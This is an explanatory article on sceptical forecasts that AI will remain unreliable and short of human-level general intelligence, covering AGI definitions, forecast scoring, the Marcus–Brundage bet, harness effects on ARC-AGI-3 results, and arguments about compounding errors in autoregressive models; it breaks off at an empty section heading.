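# Predictions that AI will stay flawed and below human level, and how they are tested

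## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

The most capable general-purpose AI systems of the 2020s are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Several of the people who build these systems expect future versions to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and a few say AGI has already arrived. Other researchers and commentators expect such systems to keep making strange mistakes and to stay short of human general intelligence, however well they do on tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the best known of these sceptics. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at AMI Labs, holds a related view of LLMs.

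### Three claims

Sceptical forecasts usually combine three claims. The ceiling claim is that the present approach cannot reach human-level general ability. The pace claim is that human-level ability will arrive later than others expect. The reliability claim is that systems will keep failing unpredictably even as their average scores rise.

A person can hold one of these claims without the others. In his 2022 essay for Scientific American, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus granted that machines may someday be as smart as people or smarter. But he put general-purpose, human-level AI "likely decades away" and complained that the field was still stuck on making AI reliable. He was making claims about pace and reliability, without claiming that machines could never reach human level. If a system matched people across most intellectual work in 2030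 but still occasionally invented court cases, Marcus would have been wrong about pace and right about reliability.

The optimists split in the same way. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expects AGI "within the next couple years" but thinks it will still be "jagged", very strong at some things and oddly weak at others. He rejects the ceiling and pace claims but concedes a fair part of the reliability claim. LeCun's doubts concern LLMs in particular, and he is working on a different technology. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* compared his view with that of Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, who thinks AGI is possible within five years. Both men would be right if AGI arrived in that time from something other than an LLM.

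Different observations count against each claim. A single system of the present kind would refute the ceiling claim if it reached human level by a standard that both sides had accepted beforehand. No number of failures could prove the claim, but it would gain support if abilities stayed flat while computing power, data and engineering effort grew.

The phrase "of the present kind" is ambiguous because hardly anyone now tests a bare LLM. Developers turn it into an agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, and they surround it with a harness, the ordinary software that manages its tools, memory and context. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system and acknowledges that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness. The effect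 can be large. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves. The model scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who asserts a ceiling has to say in advance which of these results would count as the present approach succeeding.

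The pace claim needs a date for AGI and, because it is a comparison, the other side's date too. If AGI arrives early, the claim is refuted. Each year without AGI supports it, though often only slightly, as the arithmetic at the end of this section shows.

Researchers can already test the reliability claim on existing systems. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, rather than how often it succeeds on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when run again), robustness (whether it copes when someone rewords the request or a tool fails), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are).

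Their measure of consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average score. For each task they take the share of repeated runs that succeed, *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each score 50% overall. One solves the same half of the tasks on every run and never solves the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds half the time on every task, so its consistency is 0. A user can learn which tasks to trust the first agent with, but not the second. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if the areas of work where it is weak are difficult to locate.

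The failure users know best is the hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations alone do not settle the reliability claim, since people make false statements too. It would count against the claim if successive models' failures became rarer on repeated runs, and easier to predict, in step with their gains in accuracy.

The time horizon measures both ability and reliability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks. A fast-growing 50% horizon is evidence against the pace claim but is compatible with the reliability claim, because the model still fails about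 half of the tasks at that length.

### Why human level is not a point

All three claims compare AI with people, and the result depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current capabilities as jagged, with AI strong on well-scoped tasks in software and mathematics but liable to be thrown off by simple errors in a multi-step project. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists graduate-level science questions among the tests on which AI has passed an expert baseline, and housework by robots among the tasks that people still do better. Ben Goertzel, who helped bring the term AGI into use, described OpenAI's earlier model o3, in a remark that Marcus quotes, as "way superhuman in some ways and badly subhuman in others". Averaging such uneven results into a single level would omit most of what a forecaster would want to know.

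Whether a system counts as human-level also depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define levels for DeepMind in which a "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. They count only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing uses adults who are fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, propose a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and they look for strength in all ten of the mental faculties they list. On a task such as drafting a contract, the skilled adults are lawyers, while most people in the broad sample have never drafted one. The same system could therefore beat nearly everyone in the broad sample and fall below the median lawyer.

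Test conditions also matter. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, AI passed a diagnosis test that compared it with generalist physicians who could not use search. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions and tools, which would rule out this comparison unless the AI could not use search either.

### Definitions of AGI

Published definitions of artificial general intelligence differ on these choices. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped coin the term, said in 2023 that he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus's 2022 definition, which he still stands by, covers any flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed a person's.

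Marcus and Legg disagree about how well an AGI must perform. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus replied to Legg that nobody would buy a calculator just because it was better than the average person at arithmetic; people expect it to be right every time. His example shows that beating a typical person is a low bar for a machine that people depend on. But it also sets a higher standard than his own definition, which requires reliability comparable to a person's and so allows a person's rate of error. A forecaster who uses Marcus's definition would need to specify which standard applies.

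Building reliability into the definition of AGI also makes any prediction about when AGI will arrive a prediction about reliability. If AGI must be as reliable as a person, the jagged system that Brockman expects is not AGI, whatever else it can do. Marcus could predict "no AGI by 2030" and Brockman "AGI by 2028", and the same machine could make both predictions correct under their different definitions.

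Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace such phrases with a score. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt the tests that psychologists use on people to ten abilities, each worth 10%. By their count, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Marcus is a co-author, as are several people far more worried than he is about AGI coming soon, so the definition has some support from both camps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not settle whether performance in response to prompts is enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes a more basic objection.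 It denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

These definitions differ so much that people can look at the same facts and sincerely report either that AGI is here or that it is nowhere near. Four researchers argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Johnson, summarising their case for the University of California, lists passing for human in conversation, expert performance, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs as three tiers of evidence. The four researchers hold that frontier LLMs meet the first two and that general intelligence does not require the third. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on tests, even many of them, is poor evidence of flexibility and reliability in the world. Jensen Huang,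 the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society noted, so nobody can score their claims as stated.

### Scoring a forecast

A scorable forecast has resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. Elon Musk once predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which sets a deadline but no test. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false" but notes that jagged capabilities make it difficult to evaluate. Khoja's forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* includes a test as well as a deadline. It gives a 90% probability that, by the end of March 2027, agents will manage software tasks that take people eight hours or more, with a success rate of at least 50%.

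Predictions that are harder to score need judges. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published by Marcus and Brundage in December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of an unseen film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may count a task as feasible if someone could get a system to do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They also tightened a vague item about translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form, which now requires success on 20 papers out of 20. Whether a biography is "engaging" or a book is "Pulitzer-caliber" is still a matter of taste, which is presumably why the judges have broad discretion.

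Once events have resolved, two standard measures apply to the probabilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things to which a forecaster gives 80%, about 80% should come true. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. (Rabanser and colleagues use the same two measures on agents' confidence in their own work, but they subtract the Brier score from 1, so in their results higher is better.)

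Suppose that ten yes-or-no questions resolve and five of the events happen. Ann gave each event a 50% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben gave 80% to five of the events, of which four happened, and 20% to the other five, of which one happened. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is better, at 0.16, because he could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cara gave 100% to the five events Ben had rated likely and 0% to the rest. She was wrong twice, and each error added a full point to her total, so her average over the ten questions is 0.20. She separated likely events from unlikely ones as well as Ben did, but she scored worse because she was overconfident.

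Exaggeration also worsens a forecaster's Brier score on average. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best in expectation by stating the probability they believe.

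A good score can be very weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI better than others do. If a sceptic gives 99% to "no AGI this year", a typical forecaster gives 95%, and the year ends without AGI, the sceptic has the better Brier score, 0.0001 against 0.0025. How far this outcome should move an onlooker depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one view gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it. Here it is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the sceptic by 51 to 49. If both repeated their forecasts for ten years and AGI never came, the combined ratio would be only about 1.5. Had AGI arrived in the first year, the ratio would have been 5 to 1 against the sceptic.

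A prediction is informative when rival views give it very different probabilities. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2075 give it nearly the same probability of arriving next year, so its failure to arrive by then would barely help show which of them is right. They might disagree sharply about a nearer-term question, such as whether an agent will pass a particular consistency test by a given date. If one forecaster puts the chance at 20% and the other at 80%, either result changes the odds that one is right rather than the other by a factor of four.

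The bet between Marcus and Brundage comes close to this ideal. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he breaks even if his probability of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus stated no probability, and both men warn readers not to infer one from the odds. A crowd of 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, according to an early copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If Brundage loses, the result will favour the crowd's forecast over the 91% break-even figure by about nine to one, and if he wins, it will favour the 91% figure by about five to one.

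Marcus could win the bet without adding any support to the ceiling claim. Three of the ten tasks call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre science. Brundage would still lose if a system did the other seven, which include everything on the list that the two men would expect of an ordinary adult or an expert. Marcus would then have been right about when machines would rival the most gifted people.

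## Arguments that current systems lack an ability they need

No number of failures can prove that AI has a ceiling, so people who believe in one usually argue from how the systems work. They tend to argue that general intelligence requires a certain ability, that LLMs lack it, and that neither more training nor any ordinary addition to an LLM will supply it. They conclude that AI of the present kind will stop short of human level. The first two premises describe a gap in today's systems, but the argument also needs the third to show that this kind of AI can't close it. The third premise is usually the hardest to defend.

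### Rules that reach beyond the examples

Gary Marcus made his version of the argument in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, long before LLMs existed. He discussed a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. A person who sees a few such examples concludes that the output always equals the input, and so copies odd numbers correctly too. The network's examples all ended in 0, so when it was given an odd number, it replaced the final 1 with a 0.

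A rule with a variable, such as "for any x, output x", covers cases nobody has seen before. Marcus argues that neural networks learn the regularities of their examples instead of such rules, yet an intelligent system constantly faces cases unlike its examples. He also argues that more examples will not help enough, because new cases never run out. He concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside its networks, a combination researchers call neurosymbolic AI.

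Some people who build LLMs accept the first premise, at least in part. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in autumn 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026).

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a Tufts University experiment as evidence that hybrids do better. The experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces without putting a larger one on a smaller one. The researchers compared two networks of a kind popular in robotics, which turn images and instructions into movements, with a hybrid that joined a network to a conventional planning program. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better network 34%. With four blocks, a version that was new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78% of the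 time and both networks failed. But a planner is well suited to a puzzle with fixed rules, and the researchers had built one into the hybrid, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a network could learn to use rules without one.

Large models can already do some of this. An LLM can follow a new rule given in the prompt, with no change to the network, as long as the rule fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when Astra met unfamiliar games, it wrote down their mechanics as logical rules, in an algebraic shorthand it made up as it went along, and used them to plan its moves. One note recorded the lengths of a set of mechanisms, and another gave the order in which to extend and retract them. This is symbolic reasoning about new situations, using symbols that a network produced. Marcus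 can fairly reply that LLMs do it unreliably, but then his argument supports the reliability claim better than the ceiling claim.

### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that learning from text alone does not teach a system to plan. Planning requires predicting what would happen if an agent took one action rather than another, and in the physical world this takes an internal model of how things move, break and get in each other's way. Text records little of this, and a network can become good at predicting the next word without learning to predict the consequences of actions. In a 2022 essay that The Yale Review quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning concluded that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun favours replacing such systems with another kind of neural network, which would learn largely from video, predict the next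 state of a scene in abstract terms and search through possible actions. He also has a separate, mathematical argument about errors that accumulate from word to word.

Sutskever took the opposite view in 2023, arguing that to predict text very well, a network has to learn about the world that produced it. In his example, a detective story ends just as the detective is about to name the culprit, and a model that reliably predicts the name must have followed the clues. The example shows that understanding improves prediction, but not how much understanding a network acquires in practice or whether it can use what it has learned to plan.

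The phrase "language alone" is also out of date. Developers now train many of their models on images as well as text, then on tasks where success depends on what the model does. In one advanced test setup where Astra could run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards: one to find routes, one to handle combat, one to model the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. So a system based on an LLM can build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it. ARC Prize points out that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a kitchen or a building site.

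LeCun's argument therefore holds up best for physical work. It is relevant to the ceiling claim only if the definition of AGI includes physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

When LeCun joined a company working on reasoning and world models, Marcus interpreted the move as a conversion to his own programme in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. Both men agree that an LLM alone is not enough. But the world model LeCun has proposed need not contain explicit rules, so its success would support his criticism of LLMs without showing that Marcus's remedy was necessary.

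### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes between having a skill and being able to acquire one. A system may do well at a task because its builders prepared it, either with practice or with their own knowledge of the solution. In Chollet's view, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skills. LLMs have trained on far more text than anyone could read, so their test scores may largely reflect preparation. Chollet concludes that high scores on familiar kinds of task are poor evidence of general intelligence.

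An early result on ARC-AGI-3 fits this distinction. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness.

Unlike LeCun's argument, Chollet's does not imply a ceiling. Marcus quotes Chollet's proposed practical test for AGI, which is met when it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI cannot. Shane Legg of DeepMind accepted the test, provided it covered only cognitive problems.

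The gap has narrowed quickly on Chollet's own measure. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would still need more actions than people to work out a new game, even when it succeeded. With OpenAI's memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a milestone but did not claim that Astra was an AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

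It is harder to establish how much preparation lies behind such results. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is an obvious way to close a known gap. Developers can have a model attempt many problems that a program can check, then adjust the network to make the steps that led to success more likely.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) suggests that Claude Opus 5 may have done so well on ARC-AGI-3 partly because Anthropic developed it after the test's format had become public. Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

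An optimist can reply that developers may keep training models on one kind of task after another until few kinds are left. Chollet would say that a general intelligence should not need to be trained on each kind. The two views lead to different predictions about transfer, which is how much practice on one kind of puzzle helps with a kind that nobody trained the model for. If transfer grows as models train on more kinds of task, this training would be producing the ability that Chollet has in mind.

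### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton (a founder of reinforcement learning), Dwarkesh Patel (a podcaster) and Andrej Karpathy (a founding member of OpenAI) all stress that LLMs do not retain what they learn from their own work. A new employee remembers their mistakes and is far more useful six months later. An LLM's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after release, and it loses whatever it picks up during a session when that session ends. If most jobs depend on knowledge that people acquire by doing them, an LLM in those jobs will stay at the level of a new employee.

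In a 2025 essay, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. No student would learn to play this way. In an interview with Patel later that year, Karpathy said that people seem to consolidate the day's experience during sleep, and that LLMs have no equivalent process.

Patel and Karpathy expect researchers to solve the problem eventually, so their claim is about how fast AI will progress. Sutton thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point. He argues that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they lack a goal that would let them learn from experience when they are wrong.

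Sutton's remedy is also nearly the opposite of Marcus's. His 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that take advantage of more computing power repeatedly outperform systems with human knowledge built in. If he is right, adding rules to an LLM would be another mistake.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly addresses Sutton's argument, because it gives a model a goal and shows it when it has failed. But developers do this training before release, so it barely addresses the argument about learning on the job. External memory is a more direct response to that argument. Software outside the network saves what the model has found out and returns it when needed.

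OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a simple case in which some of a model's apparent inability to learn came from the test setup. The official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One of OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

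Those settings help within one long task, while other software carries memory from one session to the next. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found that the agent in OpenAI's Codex maintains its own memory across sessions. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a harness was automatically revised based on its agent's performance. Long-term memory contributed to the resulting improvement, but changes to the standing instructions alone did not.

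Patel anticipated this reply. He doubted that a written summary could hold the tacit knowledge people build up, except perhaps in software engineering, where so much of the work is already text. Evidence from coding harnesses can't settle that doubt, because it comes from the one field he excepted. A better test would be to give an agent the same job in a field such as event planning for six months, without retraining it, and measure whether its error rate fell as a new employee's would.

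### Uneven ability

In *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, infers from the way LLMs fail that whatever models of the world they contain "are not like ours". She suggests that this is because they learned by passively predicting text, without a body, aims of their own or the chance to intervene in the world. In people, one skill is a fair guide to similar skills, and someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do sums, but LLMs don't follow this pattern. Researchers at Apple took a simple problem about counting kiwis and added that five of them were smaller than average, which makes no difference to the total. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

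Even if Mitchell is right that AI systems understand things differently from humans, their understanding could still be good enough. Someone who needs a correct proof can use one from a system that does not think like a mathematician, if the proof can be checked. Mitchell does not claim that AI can never reach human level, and she accepts that current systems can assist or even replace people in some areas.

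Her argument is stronger as a criticism of how people test AI. An employer can learn about a human candidate from an exam for lawyers because people with the skills it tests tend to have other skills that it leaves out. If an LLM can have the tested skills without the others, the same exam result is much less informative.

Mitchell also warns that a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler. Failures can also mislead. Anyone who took GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 score as a pure measure of reasoning would have underrated the model.

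### Whether a model with a harness is still an LLM

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The leak contained the harness but not the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus wrote that the leak proved Claude Code was "NOT a pure LLM". He pointed to a central component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it a long series of if-then conditions, and called this classical symbolic AI. He attributed Claude Code's improvement to its neurosymbolic design rather than to scaling.

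According to Infobae, Marcus said in an interview published on 7 November 2026 that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional code since late 2023. He said they had let the public believe they were simply making the models bigger.

Specialists in neurosymbolic AI give him some support. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) describe the field as a spectrum that includes LLMs that use tools, but they distinguish between tight and loose combinations of neural and symbolic parts. In AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, the network searches for proofs in a formal language, and software verifies each one. An LLM with tools chooses which tool to call and interprets the result, and it can make mistakes at both steps. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that build symbolic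 constraints into the network from those that keep the two in separate layers. Claude Code is a loose combination with separate layers.

The component that Marcus singled out is also less like a reasoning system than his description suggests. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* (2026) repeats one programmer's list of its functions, including the agent loop, rate limits, cloud login, plug-in loading and recovery from interruptions. Any large program has code like this, and none of these functions involves reasoning about the user's problem. Infobae quotes Marcus as saying that symbolic AI "is, in reality, computer programming", but that definition would make a payroll system symbolic AI and any LLM offered through a website a hybrid.

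Some rules in a harness do improve reliability. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to give its answers in an exact format, and Infobae reports that it did so 93% of the time on OpenAI's test. The figure reached 100% only when OpenAI added code that prevented any other output. Similarly, a customer-service agent told never to refund more than $500 may occasionally disobey, but it cannot exceed the limit if the payment program enforces it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes more ambitious versions, such as VeriPlan, in which an LLM writes plans and a program checks them against a formal specification. Marcus has a good case that explicit rules can give guarantees that a network on its own does not.

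It is harder to show that the rules explain the rise in ability. Barbaste and colleagues describe a harness of about 100 lines with reported scores on a standard coding test in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger. The comparison is loose because the developers used different models and reported their own figures. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code that each new model makes unnecessary. He said that most of what is left, apart from the visual interface, handles safety, permissions and automatic checks.

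ARC-AGI-3 separates the effects of the model and the harness more clearly, because ARC Prize can hold either one fixed. Infobae reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% in the minimal harness and 99.1% in one adapted to its maker's memory features, which had also helped Astra do far better. In the minimal harness, the best score by any model rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, so most of the improvement came without any change to the harness. The adapted harness helps the model keep track of its own work but contains no rules about the games, which supports the case for external memory more than the case for symbolic reasoning.

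Explicitly symbolic methods can add ability too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public part of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with a neural system, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, at far greater cost. The main advantage of symbolic methods here is their low cost, at least until somebody combines them with a network as strong as the best LLMs.

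### What remains of the ceiling claim

Whether the claim "LLMs alone will fail" can be tested depends on what "alone" means. If it means a network that only predicts text, with no later training, tools or memory, the claim may well be true, but hardly anyone is still counting on such a system. If any surrounding program makes a system a hybrid, the claim is impossible to test in practice, because every useful agent has such a program, and its successes would count in favour of hybrids while its failures counted against LLMs.

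Marcus comes close to this position. He treats Claude Code as a vindication, but in the November interview he dismisses the additions to LLMs as patches and says the field must start from scratch. He can reconcile the two statements, since he has always called the hybrid a starting point that still needs knowledge, reasoning and world models. But he would have to say which future success would prove him wrong.

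The third meaning is testable, and Chollet has supplied most of the rules a test would need. In his response to OpenAI's results, reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings available to every user. By this standard, an LLM is "alone" if nobody has told it how to solve the task. A sceptic could then predict that no such system will pass a given set of new tasks by a given date, and both sides could check the result.

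Some systems would still be hard to classify under Chollet's standard. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model work out each game's rules, write them as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. The paper reports a score of about 99% on the public games, but ARC Prize has not verified this figure, which depends on rerunning low-scoring games with a second model and keeping the better score. Chollet's standard would exclude the harness if its makers tailored it to the benchmark, but would presumably allow the same method as a standard feature of a commercial product. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

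To hold up, a claim that AI has a ceiling therefore has to name an ability that general-purpose additions and further training will not supply. The best candidates among the arguments above are lasting learning on the job and competence in the physical world, though the evidence so far shows only that current systems fall short in both, not that future systems must. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* recommends neurosymbolic designs but concedes that a purely neural agent could in principle meet its criteria. Chiatti and colleagues go further, arguing that fully reliable inference will always need symbolic methods alongside neural ones. They base this on a theoretical result, according to which the geometry that lets a network generalise also makes forgetting and false recall inevitable.

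## Mathematical arguments that errors multiply or cannot be removed

People cite several mathematical results against LLMs, including the theorem behind Chiatti and colleagues' argument. Some concern long tasks, where a system that rarely makes a mistake on any one step will still usually make one somewhere. Others are proofs that no system of a given kind can avoid every mistake. The disputes are mostly about whether the assumptions describe real systems and whether the conclusions also apply to people.

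### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun made the best-known argument about long tasks in a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose every step has a probability *e* of going wrong. The first two steps both succeed with probability (1 − *e*)², and all of *n* steps succeed with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If the error rate is 1%, 100 steps are all correct 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps are all correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

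The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of error whatever happened earlier, and that the system never corrects an error, so a single one ruins the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions before using the formula.

Correcting errors makes a long run much more likely to succeed. Suppose the system still errs on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a run of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time.

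Correcting a fixed share of errors only postpones the decline, since this better system's success rate is back to 37% at 1,000 steps. The share of errors left uncorrected has to keep falling as tasks get longer. If each extra check catches 90% of what the earlier checks missed, a second check restores 90% success at 1,000 steps and a third does so at 10,000, so the number of checks per step grows far more slowly than the length of the task. But this calculation fails if the checks tend to miss the same errors, as they may when a model reviews its own work. LeCun's argument is therefore weakest in fields such as programming, where an agent can run the code and see whether it works, and stronger where mistakes go unnoticed until much later.

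It is also unclear what should count as a step. LeCun treated each token as a step, but most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, and a model can correct a mistake later in its answer. The relevant error rate counts only mistakes that the rest of the answer does not correct, and nobody can calculate it from a model's accuracy on single tokens.

Sinha and colleagues rearranged the formula to find how long a task a system can complete. At a 50% success rate, the length is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*) steps, which is 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 for 0.1%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would appear as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, which is easy to mistake for a plateau. The formula, which LeCun offered as a reason for pessimism, therefore also implies that tiny gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. Deriving a ceiling from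 it requires a separate argument that the error rate cannot fall below some level.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption of a constant error rate, using a task with nearly trivial steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. One wrong total makes every later total wrong, so the researchers also scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total.

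All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, the open Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation record to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. Accuracy had fallen somewhat by turn 100 even when the record was completely correct, which they attributed to the length of the text. It fell further with every increase in the share of planted errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may treat a record full of mistakes as a pattern to continue. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length but remained sensitive to planted errors.

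LeCun's formula overestimates these models' accuracy, since one error makes the next more likely. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the training rewards success instead of plausible continuation. They also note that the models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have worked out each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that did not reason.

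In another test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning first, no large model got past about six words. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. On LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result implies one uncorrected error in roughly 10,000 steps. Adding up a list is an artificial task that a system could split into independent parts, so the result is weak evidence of how long an agent could work on a real project. But autoregressive models in 2025 could carry out thousands of steps without the collapse in accuracy that a 1% error rate would produce.

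### Failure per minute of human work

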